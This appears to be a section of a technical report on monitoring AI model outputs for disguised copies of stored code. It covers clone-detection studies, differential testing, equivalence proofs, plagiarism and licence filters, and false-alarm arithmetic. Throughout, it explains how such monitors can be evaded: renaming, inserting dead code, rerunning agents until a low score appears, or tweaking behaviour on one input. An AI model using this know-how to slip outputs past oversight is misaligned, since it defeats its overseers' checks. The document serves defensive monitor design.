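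Names that describe something other than what the code does can mislead a judge. In a master's thesis at Osaka University, *Impact of Identifier Names and Syntactic Similarity on LLM-Based Type-4 Clone Detection*, Inoue (2026) tested this on FEMPD, the Java dataset whose matching methods pass each other's tests. Inoue replaced the names of methods, arguments and variables with numbered placeholders and asked six models to judge the pairs with and without the original names.

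| Model | F1 with names | F1 without names |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4.1 | 86% | 88% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 84% | 84% |
| Phi-4 | 83% | 84% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 81% | 75% |
| CodeLlama 7B | 70% | 74% |
| CodeGemma 7B | 15% | 24% |

Flagging every pair in this dataset would give an F1 of 76%, so CodeLlama and CodeGemma were of no use with or without the names. Only Gemma 3 did better with the names.

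Method names caused the most trouble. When Inoue restored only those, GPT-4.1 wrongly accepted 94 non-matching pairs that it had rejected before, and correctly rejected only 34 that it had wrongly accepted. The 94 pairs had more similar method names, on average, than the pairs it continued to reject. The near-copy that adds up odd numbers but is still called `sum_even` could mislead a judge in the same way. Replacing method names with numbered placeholders before the judge sees the code would remove this misleading cue.

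Removing names doesn't help with code with a different structure. With names removed, GPT-4.1's recall was still about 19 points lower for pairs with the least similar syntax trees than for pairs with the most similar ones.

### Running both programs on the same inputs

Differential testing compares what two programs do instead of how they are written:

1. Generate many inputs of a kind that both programs accept.
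2. Run both programs on each input.
3. Compare the results, including any errors.
4. Report the first input on which they differ or, if there is none, the number of inputs on which they agreed.

The table applies this to `sum_even`, the version with a different algorithm, and the odd-number near-copy.

| Input | Original | Different algorithm | Odd-number near-copy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| [] | 0 | 0 | 0 |
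| [1, 3, 4] | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| [−3, 2] | 2 | 2 | −3 |
| [2, 0.3] | 2 | 1.9999999999999998 | 0 |

The near-copy disagrees with the original on the third input, so the two aren't equivalent. The different algorithm also disagrees with the original on the last input, but that only matters if the function has to accept decimals. A disagreement shows that two programs aren't equivalent only when both are supposed to handle the input.

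Agreement gives a weaker, statistical kind of evidence. If two programs differ on a share p of the inputs that the generator produces, the chance that n independent random tests all agree is

(1 − p)^n

With 1,000 tests, a difference that affects 1% of inputs goes undetected about once in 23,000 attempts, but one that affects 0.1% goes undetected 37% of the time. The formula also covers only inputs that the generator can produce. If a copy of `sum_even` ignored everything after the 10,000th element, tests on shorter lists would never detect the difference.

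Existing test suites are often too small to catch rewrites that change a program's behavior. In *A Differential Fuzzing-Based Evaluation of Functional Equivalence in LLM-Generated Code Refactorings*, Dristi and Dwyer (2026) had six language models simplify Python programs or make them faster. They then ran each original and its rewrite on 1,000 to 2,000 generated inputs. Between 19% and 35% of the rewrites behaved differently from the original, depending on the model. Of the 933 rewrites that behaved differently, 202 passed all the tests that came with the original program.

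The generator needs rules that define which inputs are valid. Dristi and Dwyer reused rules that GPT-4 had inferred from the programs and people had then checked. A monitor would need such rules for every item in its reference set, though the owner could prepare them in advance.

Choosing inputs by reading the code can expose differences that random inputs miss. *Disproving Program Equivalence with LLMs* (Allamanis and Yin, 2025) describes ProbeGen, in which a language model reads both programs and proposes inputs that might make their outputs differ. ProbeGen runs both programs on those inputs, and the model uses the results to choose the next ones. It found real differences in about 18% of the programs that had passed a benchmark's tests. A model that misunderstands the code may miss a difference, but it can't report a false one, because the programs have to disagree when they run.

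Some of the differences that Allamanis and Yin's method finds are irrelevant. Two functions that count a word regardless of capital letters disagreed on Greek text, because one converted "ΣΣ" to "σς" and the other to "σσ". This difference might matter in software for Greek users but not in a student exercise. Allamanis and Yin filter out such cases with a second prompt, which sometimes discards real differences.

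Behavioural tests can also compare many programs at once. In *Analyzing the dependability of Large Language Models for code clone generation*, Eagal, Stolee and Ore (2025) gave GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and CodeLlama solutions to 36 programming problems and asked for equivalent versions in Java, 20 for each prompt. They ran each set of 20 with its original and grouped the programs whose outputs agreed. If all 21 were in one group, every version had kept the original's function, at least on the inputs tested.

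The models often failed to preserve a program's behavior when the new version looked very different. With less random settings, more versions behaved like the original, but they also looked more like it. With more random settings, harder problems or an original in another language, the versions varied more, and more of them failed to compile, crashed or behaved differently. Someone trying to evade a monitor is therefore more likely to break the program the more they change how it looks. However, all three models are old, and an evader can also run tests and keep only the versions that work.

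### Code that cannot run on its own

`sum_even` needs only a list, but many functions in real software depend on a database, a network connection or other parts of their project. An AI model's output may also be an incomplete fragment. Testing such code means supplying the missing parts or writing stand-ins for them. An inaccurate stand-in can make equivalent functions give different results or hide a real difference between them.

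Dristi and Dwyer had to discard 830 of their 4,368 rewrites because they didn't compile or took too long, even though the originals were complete programs from standard benchmarks. A monitor that skipped such outputs would let them through unchecked, so its owner has to decide in advance how to handle code that can't run.

ProbeGen also requires programs that give the same result every time, so it can't handle code that depends on random numbers or the time of day. Comparing return values is not enough for functions that act on the outside world, because two functions might both return "done" after one copies a file and the other deletes it. The test has to record such effects, and it has to run in a sandbox, especially when the reference set contains harmful programs.

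### Proofs for small programs

A proof can rule out a difference on every input. Consider two functions on 8-bit numbers:

```python
def add(x, y):
    return x + y

def add_disguised(x, y):
    return (x ^ y) + 2 * (x & y)
```

The operation `x ^ y` keeps the bits that are 1 in exactly one of the numbers, and `x & y` keeps those that are 1 in both. For x = 5 and y = 3, which are 101 and 011 in binary, `x ^ y` is 6 and `x & y` is 1. The second function therefore returns 6 + 2 × 1 = 8, the same result as ordinary addition, although its text has little in common with it.

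To check the pair, a tool asks a solver whether any 16 input bits satisfy

x + y ≠ (x ^ y) + 2 × (x & y)

The solver finds no inputs for which the two functions give different results, which proves that they are equivalent. If someone wrote `x | y` instead, which keeps every bit that is 1 in either number, the solver would return a counterexample such as x = y = 1, where the results are 2 and 1, proving that the functions differ.

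*Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair* (2026) applies the same kind of query to logical formulas that language models translate from text. Its solver, Z3, settled every query in less than a second. This suggests a way to compare prose, but the language model may translate the text wrongly, and the solver can't detect such errors.

Compiler developers use equivalence checks to make sure the compiler hasn't changed a program's behaviour. Translation validation compares one program before and after the compiler has transformed it, which is easier than proving that the compiler is correct for all programs. *ForTress* (2026) credits George Necula's work in 2000 with applying this idea to optimising compilers. A monitor could use the same method by treating the stored item as the original program and the new output as the transformed one.

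Alive2 is the leading proof tool for LLVM, a widely used compiler system. *LLVM Translation Validation Automated with Large Language Models and Lean* (Liao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes three limits on what Alive2 can prove. It can run out of time on long or complicated code. It works only with fixed number sizes, so a proof for 8-bit numbers doesn't cover 64-bit ones. It also checks loops only up to a set number of rounds, so with a limit of four, it would prove nothing about `sum_even` on a list of five numbers.

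Liao and colleagues built a tool called Trivet to get past these limits. It makes two attempts at the same time:

- **Proof:** The tool writes the outline of a proof and fills in the routine steps. A language model supplies the rest.
- **Counterexample:** The language model proposes an input on which the programs differ, and the tool turns it into a proof that the transformation is wrong.

Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs, accepts or rejects each proof the language model writes. Its error messages help the model try again. The model's mistakes can waste time but can't produce a false verdict. Trivet proved all 74 correct transformations in a test set and refuted 73 of the 74 incorrect ones. Alive2 proved 20 of the 30 correct ones with fixed number sizes and no loops, and ran out of time on the other 10.

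These tools prove refinement, which is slightly weaker than equivalence because it lets the new version do anything on inputs where the original's behaviour is undefined, such as those that make it divide by zero. A monitor's owner who wants strict equivalence would need to prove that each version refines the other.

The transformations in this test are also small, compiler-style changes, and they cover only a restricted class of loops. Proving that two algorithms give the same results usually takes an extra idea. For `sum_even` on whole numbers, the idea is that the sum of the even numbers equals the total minus the sum of the odd numbers. All three sums are 0 for an empty list. Adding an even number changes the total and the even sum by the same amount, and adding an odd number changes the total and the odd sum by the same amount, so the equation holds for lists of every length. Lean can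 check an argument like this, but a person or a language model has to find it first.

ForTress uses language models to translate Fortran programs into Python and formally checks the translation rules, so one proof can cover every program to which a rule applies. This works when the owner controls the translation, but someone who disguises a program won't reveal which rules they used.

Even a perfect equivalence prover would be easy to evade if it were the only check. Someone could change a forbidden program to return a different result on one input that nobody will ever use, and the prover would correctly report that the two programs are not equivalent. Differential testing would still show that they agree on practically every input, which is better evidence that the output is a disguised copy.

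## Similarity checks in use: plagiarism, licensing and vulnerable code

Teachers, licence auditors and security researchers already use similarity checks to find copied code. Many of these checks compare text or syntax instead of embeddings, but they have to handle the same kinds of rewrites.

### How plagiarism detectors compare programs

MOSS and JPlag are two widely used plagiarism detectors for programming assignments. JPlag compares two programs in three steps:

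1. It converts each program into a sequence of tokens that stand for elements of syntax, such as an assignment or the start of a loop.
2. It looks for runs of tokens that occur in both programs and ignores any run below a minimum length, which is 12 by default for Python.
3. It reports the share of the tokens that these runs cover.

The tokens leave out names, comments and layout, so the renamed version of `sum_even` produces the same sequence as the original. They leave out numbers too, so the near-copy that adds up odd numbers also looks identical.

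MOSS uses a method called winnowing, which *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (Gurioli, D'Ascenzo et al., 2026) explains in detail. The program removes comments and white space, then computes a number, called a hash, for every run of a few characters. It then slides a window along the hashes and keeps the smallest hash in each window. With a window of four, the hashes 41, 12, 57, 30, 25, 63 give the minimums 12, 12 and 25, so the program stores only 12 and 25. Two texts that share a long enough passage always have at least one stored hash in common.

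Both methods depend on unbroken runs of matching code. `sum_even` has only about a dozen tokens, so one unused statement in the middle can leave no run long enough for JPlag to count.

### Student programs rewritten by language models

Sağlam and Schmid (2025) measured the effect of such changes in *Evaluating Software Plagiarism Detection in the Age of AI*. They took student programs from six assignments, automatically disguised some of them, and compared each disguised program with its source. The table gives the lowest and highest median similarity across the assignments used in each test.

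| Pairs compared | JPlag alone | JPlag with two defences |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Unrelated student programs | 0% to 16% | 7% to 17% |
| Source and copy with unused code | 5% to 20% | 74% to 100% |
| Source and refactored copy (Java only) | 14% to 35% | 25% to 41% |
| Source and GPT-4 rewrite | 20% to 67% | 19% to 83% |

One defence works out which statements depend on each other, deletes statements that have no effect and puts the rest in a standard order. The other joins matches separated by a small gap. Together they undid most of the damage from unused code, but they helped far less against refactoring and GPT-4.

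GPT-4's rewriting hid copying much better on some assignments than on others. On an assignment about minimum spanning trees, its rewrites had a median similarity of 67% to their sources, compared with 0% for unrelated programs, so a teacher would easily notice most of them. On one C++ assignment, the medians were 20% for rewrites and 10% for unrelated programs, and many rewrites looked no more suspicious than independent work. Sağlam and Schmid used 15 prompts, some asking for only small changes. GPT-4 is also an old model, and its rewrites were not guaranteed to still work.

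*Same Same But Different* (2025) reports that a newer defence, Nocte, significantly outperforms earlier ones against refactoring and inserted code and otherwise matches them.

In *An Embedding-Based Approach for Identifying LLM-Generated Code in Student Assignments*, Gacek (2025) had GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash solve each assignment and rewrite their solutions several times, creating a reference set of answers a student might get from a chatbot. The system removed comments, embedded the reference solutions and the students' programs, and flagged any student program whose cosine similarity to a reference solution was above 0.94.

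Gacek ran the system on 509 submissions from an algorithms course. On one task with 102 submissions, most scores were between 0.84 and 0.94, and a submission with only the function's first line still scored about 0.60. One flagged program scored 0.96 and used the same unusual variable name, `owner`, as the chatbot's version. The student had submitted everything within ten minutes, and the first two attempts had failed with errors typical of pasted code.

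That evidence is persuasive for one student, but it doesn't establish the system's error rate. Nobody knew which students had used a language model, and Gacek chose the threshold after looking at the scores. Programs that Gacek considered suspicious scored between 0.90 and 0.96, so some fell below the threshold. In a separate survey of 50 students, 94% said they used language models for programming tasks, and two thirds of those said they changed the code to avoid detection. If the students on this course behaved similarly, the system may have missed many of them.

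### Public-code filters in code assistants

A related problem arises when code assistants reproduce licensed code from their training data. Most public information about their filters comes from the vendors, who describe how the products work but not how many copies the filters catch.

GitHub's *Preview* (2022) describes a filter for its assistant Copilot that blocks suggestions of 150 or more characters if they match public code, ignoring white space. According to GitHub's current documentation, Copilot compares the suggestion and its surrounding code, about 150 characters, with an index of all public repositories on GitHub. Users can choose to see a link to the matching code and its licence instead of blocking the suggestion. GitHub says the index covers billions of files and the check must finish within 10 to 20 milliseconds.

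This description fits a filter that matches text rather than one that compares embeddings. If the filter does match text, renaming a variable that appears every few lines would be enough to avoid it. `sum_even` has only 99 characters without white space, so even an exact copy would be too short to match by itself.

The filter has other gaps. GitHub updates the index every few months, and the index leaves out private repositories and code hosted elsewhere. The filter also doesn't check inline suggestions that the user has altered. GitHub says matches typically occur in fewer than 1% of suggestions, but that figure includes only the matches the filter finds. Copilot's coding agent, which works without supervision, can't block matches. It highlights them in its session log, even when the user has chosen to block them (GitHub, *Copilot coding agent supports code referencing*, 2026).

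Microsoft sells the same check through its Azure cloud service, but warns that the index includes GitHub code only up to 6 April 2023. AWS's *Using code references* describes the equivalent feature of Amazon Q more loosely, as a record of suggestions "similar to publicly available code".

Gurioli and colleagues tested whether embeddings could make this kind of search more tolerant of changes. Their system uses embeddings to pick the 100 most similar programs, then ranks those 100 by winnowing. They searched 100,000 programs for the source of short fragments, half of which had frequent words randomly renamed. The score is the average of 1/rank, so a source in first place counts as 1 and a source in second place as 1/2.

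| Fragment length | Embeddings only | Winnowing only | Both |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 7 tokens | 5.5% | 20.4% | 10.5% |
| 30 tokens | 53.8% | 68.3% | 68.9% |
| 60 tokens | 81.2% | 84.2% | 89.6% |
| 480 tokens | 98.8% | 97.8% | 99.3% |

The combination did best on fragments of 30 tokens or more. It is also much faster on large collections, because winnowing alone takes time proportional to the number of stored programs. OLMoTrace, which looks for exact runs of text, scored only 44.3% on renamed fragments of 60 tokens.

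These results cover only exact and renamed copies. Gurioli and colleagues left out heavier rewrites because such code may not have a single identifiable source. Every fragment also came from a program in the collection, so the test doesn't show how the system would handle code whose source isn't in it.

### Rewriting a whole project

A low similarity score can also serve as a defence. In the dispute over the AI rewrite of chardet, the maintainer cited a maximum JPlag similarity of 1.29% between the old and new versions. Moumoula, Nikiema and colleagues (2026), in *A Low Similarity Score Does Not Show Independence after Source-Conditioned Repository Rewriting*, tested whether such a score shows that a rewrite is independent of its source.

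In one experiment, three AI agents received the source code of six Python projects whose licences require derived works to keep the same terms. Each agent rewrote each project three times with a new architecture, then repaired each rewrite using a fixed set of behavioural tests. Of the 54 rewrites, 42 had a JPlag similarity below 25%, and 34 of those passed the tests. The tests ran only 20% to 58% of the lines in the original projects, so passing them is weak evidence of full equivalence.

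Rewrites of different projects were up to 10.5% similar to each other. In 22 cases, a rewrite was also at most 10.5% similar to its own original, even though the agent had the original open while it worked. The chardet score is in the same range, so it could come from either independent work or a rewrite made with the old code at hand.

The scores also varied widely between runs. On one project, the same agent with the same prompt produced similarities of 48.2%, 2.2% and 38.7%. For every combination of project and agent, at least one of the three runs scored below 25%. Someone who wants a low score can therefore run the agent a few times and publish the version with the lowest score.

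Moumoula and colleagues looked for other traces of the original, including the outside libraries it used. The rewrites used 54% of these libraries on average, compared with 10% for unrelated projects. But when one of the researchers wrote an independent version of each project from a specification, those versions also used 54%. A tool that swaps faces in video needs much the same libraries whoever writes it. The comparison is rough, with only one independent version per project, but it suggests that testing against unrelated projects overstates how useful a clue is, as the easy non-matches in the clone benchmarks do.

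### Vulnerable copies and their repaired versions

To tell vulnerable functions from their near-identical fixes, Bui, Tun and colleagues (2025), in *VulCoCo*, use the repaired version as a second point of comparison. Their system starts with 9,539 vulnerable functions and their fixes:

1. Remove comments from each function in the software under inspection, standardise its layout and embed it.
2. Find the most similar vulnerable function, and keep the pair if the cosine is above a threshold.
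3. Compare the candidate with the fix as well, and discard it if it is closer to the fix than to the vulnerable version.
4. Show all three functions to a language model, Claude Sonnet 4, and ask whether the candidate still has the flaw.

Suppose a candidate has a cosine similarity of 0.981 with the vulnerable function and 0.976 with the fix. Both scores exceed a threshold of 0.85, so the threshold alone can't show which one the candidate copies. The comparison in the third step keeps the candidate because it is closer to the vulnerable function. This works only if the candidate's other changes don't obscure the small difference that the fix makes.

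Bui and colleagues first tested VulCoCo on 1,000 artificial clones, half of them copies of vulnerable functions and half copies of fixes. Each vulnerable function had five true matches. On average, 68.3% of the top five results were correct, compared with 32.1% for the best earlier tool. Without the language model the figure was 63.1%, so embeddings and the comparison with the fix accounted for most of the accuracy, though the study doesn't separate their contributions. In the 15 cases where VulCoCo wrongly flagged a copy of a fix, the vulnerable and fixed versions differed by only one or two lines.

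The researchers then ran VulCoCo on ten open-source projects containing about 248,000 functions, and two of the researchers checked the results by hand. VulCoCo found 127 vulnerable clones and raised 98 false alarms, a precision of 56.4%. The strongest earlier tool, FIRE, raised no false alarms but found only 17 clones.

The study also reports 100% recall, but this counts only clones that at least one of the tested tools had found. Nobody searched the rest of the code, so a clone that every tool missed doesn't lower VulCoCo's score. Its true recall is unknown but probably lower, partly because the researchers raised the similarity threshold from 0.70 to 0.85 for this test to save money on language model calls.

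In some false alarms, the language model invented a reason for flagging the code. In one case, the real fix had corrected a data type, but the model flagged a similar function for unsafe array access. The system was still useful in practice. Bui and colleagues proposed 400 fixes to 284 projects, whose maintainers accepted 75 of them, and the work led to 15 new entries in the public register of vulnerabilities. Maintainers closed another 89, most often because their project never used the vulnerable function.

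### What the 93.6% figure counts

*An Approach for Embedding-Guided Function Reuse Detection in Embedded C Software* reports a "false-positive rate" of 93.6%, which is easy to mistake for the error rate of an embedding monitor. The study looked for functions that a company could reuse in another device. Eight embedding models proposed 4,815 pairs from six projects, counting a pair again each time another model proposed it. Every pair then went through two checks. Both functions had to pass SonarQube, a commercial tool that looks for bugs and poor coding style. Four rules written for the study tested whether the functions could replace each other, for example by requiring the same number of arguments and some overlap in the hardware they use.

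| | Compatible under the rules | Incompatible under the rules |
| --- | --- | --- |
| SonarQube passes both functions | 95 | 1,399 |
| SonarQube rejects at least one | 33 | 3,288 |

The study's own rules rejected 1,399 of the 1,494 pairs that SonarQube passed, which gives the 93.6%. This figure measures disagreement between SonarQube and those rules, and SonarQube was never meant to test hardware compatibility. The usual false positive rate would be 1,399 out of all 4,687 incompatible pairs, or 29.8%.

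In the table, only 128 of the 4,815 pairs found using embeddings, or 2.7%, satisfied the rules. But the study set each model's threshold low enough to keep every pair that satisfied the rules, which also let in many that didn't. Two functions can also do the same job on different hardware and still fail the rules, so this figure is a poor measure of how well embeddings recognise equivalent code.

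A manual check of 40 rejected pairs found 39 incompatible and one borderline. None of the 40 pairs had hardware in common, which made them the easiest kind to reject. Even so, 12 had a cosine similarity of at least 0.90.

### Differences from monitoring a model

All these systems compare new code with stored code and must pick out the similarities that deserve attention. They differ in how much code they check, what they compare it with and who acts on the result.

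| Setting | Volume | Reference set | Who reviews a match |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Student plagiarism | One batch per assignment; 50 programs make 1,225 pairs | The other submissions | A teacher |
| Copilot's filter | Every suggestion, within milliseconds | Billions of public files | The user, or nobody if the filter blocks matches |
| VulCoCo | About 248,000 functions in one scan | 9,539 vulnerable functions and their fixes | Researchers, then project maintainers |

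A monitor on a widely used AI model is closest in volume to Copilot's filter. The monitor has to check a constant stream of outputs, often before the user sees them, and true matches may be much rarer than in a class where some students copy. VulCoCo and the system of Gurioli and colleagues both handle large collections by running their slower check only on the closest matches.

A reference set that holds only forbidden programs may be far smaller than GitHub's index, leaving fewer stored items that could cause false alarms. But public code often reaches an index as an exact copy, while someone who knows that a program is forbidden has a reason to disguise it.

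Human review is harder to carry over to monitoring model outputs. Sağlam and Schmid treat a similarity score as a guide to which pairs a teacher should read first, and leave the verdict to the teacher. Teachers can also question the student or look at earlier attempts, as Gacek did. A monitor that blocks outputs automatically has no such step, so its threshold alone determines which outputs are blocked.

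However, the owner of an AI model may have better records than a teacher does. In the study of rewritten projects, only the session logs showed that the agents had used the original code. In a licensing dispute, a log of the files the model opened is therefore stronger evidence than any similarity score, although it can't show what the model remembered from training. Logs are less useful for finding forbidden programs, because those are forbidden whether or not the model copied them.

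## What the error rates mean for monitoring AI outputs

A monitor on a popular AI model must find a few matches among a very large number of harmless outputs, so even a small false positive rate can produce far more false alarms than correct detections.

### A million outputs a day

Suppose an AI model produces a million outputs a day, 100 of which are rewrites of items in the reference set, and the monitor has 80% recall and a 1% false positive rate. It catches 80 of the 100 rewrites, but it also flags 1% of the other 999,900 outputs, which adds 9,999 false alarms. Only 80 of the 10,079 alarms are correct, a precision of 0.8%.

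In general, if b is the share of outputs that are true matches,

precision = recall × b / (recall × b + false positive rate × (1 − b))

The table keeps recall at 80% and b at 1 in 10,000.

| False positive rate | False alarms per day | Precision |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 9,999 | 0.8% |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 7.4% |
| 0.01% | 100 | 44% |
| 0.001% | 10 | 89% |

Better recall barely improves precision when matches are this rare. Catching all 100 rewrites at a false positive rate of 1% would raise precision only to 1.0%. For half of the alarms to be correct, the false positive rate has to be about recall × b, or 0.008%, which is one false alarm per 12,500 harmless outputs.

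If a person needs five minutes to check an alarm, checking 10,079 alarms takes 840 hours, a day's work for about 105 people. At a false positive rate of 0.01%, two people could check the alarms in a day. If the monitor blocks outputs without review, a false positive rate of 1% keeps one harmless output in 100 from reaching the user.

The real share of matches is usually unknown. Spiesberger and colleagues estimated it for their training data by looking at the 0.1% of texts closest to each MBPP problem. About 40% of these were duplicates, which puts the share at about 4 in 10,000 texts (0.4 × 0.001). This estimate is low because it leaves out duplicates outside the top 0.1%. Rewrites of a forbidden program are probably much rarer, because MBPP problems are short, common exercises. With ten rewrites a day instead of 100, precision at a false positive rate of 0.01% drops from 44% to 7.4%.

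### What a balanced benchmark hides

Many clone benchmarks contain about as many matches as non-matches. The table shows the F1 of the same monitor, at 80% recall, on a balanced test and on the daily stream.

| False positive rate | F1 on 100 matches and 100 non-matches | F1 on the daily stream |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 88.4% | 1.6% |
| 0.01% | 88.9% | 57% |

Cutting false alarms by a factor of 100 makes a useless monitor workable but changes the benchmark score by only half a point.

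A near-perfect F1 score can also leave the false positive rate unclear. Yang and colleagues tested their combination of embedding search and GPT-4 on rephrased solutions to HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems. On 100 rephrased pairs and 100 random ones, F1 was 99.5% when both programs were in Python. Either one missed rewrite or one false alarm would produce that score. If the single error was a false alarm, the false positive rate was 1%, and only about 1% of alarms on the daily stream would be correct.

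A small test proves little, even if it produces no false alarms. Zhu and colleagues gave OpenAI's o3-mini 700 non-clones from programming contests, and it raised no false alarms. A judge with an actual false positive rate of 0.43% would have about a 5% chance of the same result, yet it would raise about 4,300 false alarms on the daily stream. Showing with 95% confidence that the rate is below 0.01% takes about 30,000 non-matches without a false alarm.

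### Larger reference sets

The monitor raises an alarm when an output is close to any stored item, so every added item is another chance of a false alarm. Suppose that a harmless output has a one-in-a-million chance of matching any particular item. With N items and independent errors, the chance of at least one false match is

1 − (1 − 0.000001)^N

For 100 items this is 0.01%. For 10,000 items it is about 1%, the rate that produced 9,999 false alarms a day. For a million items it is 63%.

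The errors are unlikely to be independent, since stored items often resemble each other and an output close to one may be close to several. Without independence, the rate for 10,000 items could be anywhere from one in a million to 1%. For example, with a quarter of its codebook, the jailbreak filter of Alanova and colleagues had a false positive rate of 63.2%. If errors were independent, the full codebook would have raised that to 1 − 0.368⁴, or 98%. The measured rate was 80.1%, which is lower than the formula predicts but still 16.9 percentage points higher than with a quarter of the codebook.

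An owner can reduce false alarms by removing near-duplicates from the reference set. Harmless outputs also recur because many users ask for the same standard code. If one such snippet keeps causing alarms, the owner can exempt that exact text. Exempting everything with a similar embedding could let real matches through.

### Adding a language model as a judge

A second check can remove most of the false alarms. Suppose the embedding search sends each flagged output and its closest stored item to an LLM judge with a recall of 90% and a false positive rate of 1%. The judge receives 80 real matches and 9,999 false ones. It accepts 72 of the real matches and about 100 of the false ones, so precision rises from 0.8% to 42%. This requires about 10,000 model calls a day.

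This calculation assumes that the judge makes errors as often on flagged pairs as on others. That is optimistic, because the embedding search selects the non-matches that look most like stored items. The judge that Spiesberger and colleagues checked by hand wrongly accepted up to 5.5% of non-duplicates. At that rate, the system would raise 550 false alarms instead of 100. The judge's recall could also be higher on flagged pairs, because the search has missed some of the hardest rewrites.

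The judge can't recover the 20 rewrites that the search missed, so even a perfect judge would leave overall recall at 80%. A lower similarity threshold would send more of these rewrites to the judge, along with many more false matches. The last row of the table assumes a search with 95% recall and a 5% false positive rate.

| Design | Judge calls per day | True alarms | False alarms | Precision |
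| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Embedding search alone | 0 | 80 | 9,999 | 0.8% |
| Search, then judge | 10,079 | 72 | 100 | 42% |
| Search, then judge with 5.5% false positives | 10,079 | 72 | 550 | 12% |
| Looser search, then judge | 50,090 | 86 | 500 | 15% |

Checking only the closest item can miss many matches. In the search by Spiesberger and colleagues, the closest item was not a duplicate for most of the Codeforces problems that had one. Sending the judge several candidates per output can catch more matches, but it also increases false alarms. If the judge has a 1% chance of wrongly accepting each pair and its errors are independent, ten candidates per output raise the chance of at least one wrong acceptance to 9.6%. The 9,999 false matches would then lead to almost 1,000 false alarms.

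### The case for a cheap first filter

Comparing a million outputs a day with 10,000 stored items takes ten billion daily comparisons. A modern graphics processor can compute that many cosines in seconds, but making that many calls to a language model would be far too expensive. Sun and colleagues make the same general point about large code collections, where embedding search still has a role because language models are expensive, slow and limited in input length.

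Producing the embeddings takes longer than comparing them, but it still takes little compute. Spiesberger and colleagues embedded 260 gigabytes of text in about two days on eight Nvidia H100 processors, using a model with 8 billion parameters. At that speed, a single processor could embed a million two-kilobyte outputs in about three hours.

Cost is a weaker argument when the owner can describe the forbidden material in a short written policy, because a language model can then read each output once, without comparing it with stored items. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes monitoring for misaligned behaviour on all external use of the model that involves tools, "with significant compute cost", so at least one company is willing to pay for such a check. A written policy is less useful for finding copies of 10,000 particular licensed functions, because the judge needs to see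 the matching function, and some search has to find it first.

A smaller trained classifier is another option. OpenAI's *Technical report Research Preview of gpt-oss-safeguard* reports that the company's policy-reading model can take a lot of time and compute, and that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good labelled examples can still be more accurate. An owner with one newly forbidden program doesn't have that many examples, but can embed and store the program immediately.

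Embeddings are a poor basis for the final decision, though. They often place near-copies that function differently as close to a stored item as real rewrites, and a threshold that suits one model can fail on another. In Yang and colleagues' HumanEval test, adding a judge improved detection of rephrased Python solutions that had been translated into C. F1 was 43.8% with CodeLlama embeddings, 77.4% with the Multi-QA model, and 97.4% with embedding search followed by GPT-4. The test was balanced, so it gives little evidence about false alarms on a real stream, but the judge did recognise translations that fixed thresholds missed. In ordinary software, where copies are scarcer, VulCoCo's similar design still raised almost as many false alarms as correct alerts.

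### What AI laboratories have published

Little public evidence shows that AI laboratories run embedding similarity monitors on model outputs. Anthropic and OpenAI have published accounts of several related systems, but these accounts don't describe comparing each output with a stored reference set or report recall for that comparison. The companies may have monitors they don't discuss.

The best-documented use of embeddings is Anthropic's system for studying how people use Claude. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, describe how it works:

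1. A language model writes a short description of each conversation, such as its topic.
2. An embedding model turns each description into a vector.
3. An algorithm called k-means groups nearby vectors into clusters.
4. A language model gives each cluster a title and a summary, and arranges the clusters in a hierarchy for analysts to explore.

Running Clio on 100,000 conversations cost an estimated $48.81, including the cost of running the language model. On 19,476 artificial conversations with known topics, Clio put 94% in the right category, compared with 5% for random guessing.

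Anthropic also uses Clio to find abuse. In one large cluster, many accounts asked for search-engine keywords on the same topic. None of the conversations broke the rules by itself, but investigators found that the accounts were working together and removed them. Clio also grouped together some abuse in formats that simple text matching would have missed.

Clio needs no reference set, so it can reveal kinds of misuse that have no stored example. But it finds patterns across many conversations, and Tamkin and colleagues warn that it isn't useful for spotting a single case of extreme misuse. The 100 rewrites in the daily stream could easily go unnoticed if they were all different. Because Clio embeds descriptions, a renamed program would probably stay close to the original, but so would a buggy version with the same stated purpose. Anthropic takes no automatic action based only on a cluster,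 and staff investigate first.

OpenAI has used embeddings as input to a classifier that checks outputs. According to OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023), an existing network, CLIP, embedded every generated image, and a small model then scored the embedding for sexual content. The AUC on the main test set was 95.6%, but the false positive rate was 10.4% at a recall of 88.1%. At that rate, a million harmless images would produce 104,000 false alarms, though the test images may have been harder to classify than ordinary ones.

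The image classifier also had trouble when only a small part of a picture was offensive. On 64 test images, many of them of this kind, OpenAI raised recall from 48.4% to 64.1% by training on pictures with a small patch pasted in. Scoring three crops of each image and keeping the highest score raised it to 78.1%. The change in training barely affected AUC on the main test set, which went from 95.7% to 95.6%, so the improvement would not have been visible from AUC alone. A code monitor has the same problem when a stored function makes up only a few lines of a long program. Splitting the program into pieces can help, but each piece adds comparisons, which create more chances for a false alarm. OpenAI's more recent *ChatGPT Images 2.0* describes a safety model that reasons about written content policies and checks the final picture.

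OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent* describes the closest published example of a two-stage monitor on outputs, which is used as a safeguard against biological weapons. A fast classifier checks all of the agent's traffic for text about biology, and a reasoning model then decides whether the text it flags as biology-related is dangerous. OpenAI doesn't say whether the first classifier uses embeddings.

| Stage | Test material | Recall | Precision |
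| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Topic classifier | Similar to normal traffic | 96.0% | 73.7% |
| Reasoning model | Deliberately difficult examples | 83.8% | 64.7% |

OpenAI chose a threshold that gave the first stage at least 95% recall, accepting that the system would sometimes block safe uses. The first stage can have high precision because biology is a fairly common topic. The reasoning model's precision was measured on a test set with many dangerous examples, so it could be far lower on real traffic. Multiplying the two recalls gives about 80%, but this is only a rough estimate of the whole system's recall because the tests used different material.

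OpenAI also looks for repeated misuse by the same account, because it expects that someone would have to probe the model for weeks or months to cause serious harm. Counting alarms per account could help an embedding monitor too. With the error rates from the daily stream, an account that produces ten rewrites triggers eight alarms on average. If errors are independent, an account with ten harmless outputs has about a 1 in 9,000 chance of triggering three or more. But a user who works on one project all day may produce many similar outputs and trigger the same false alarm each time.

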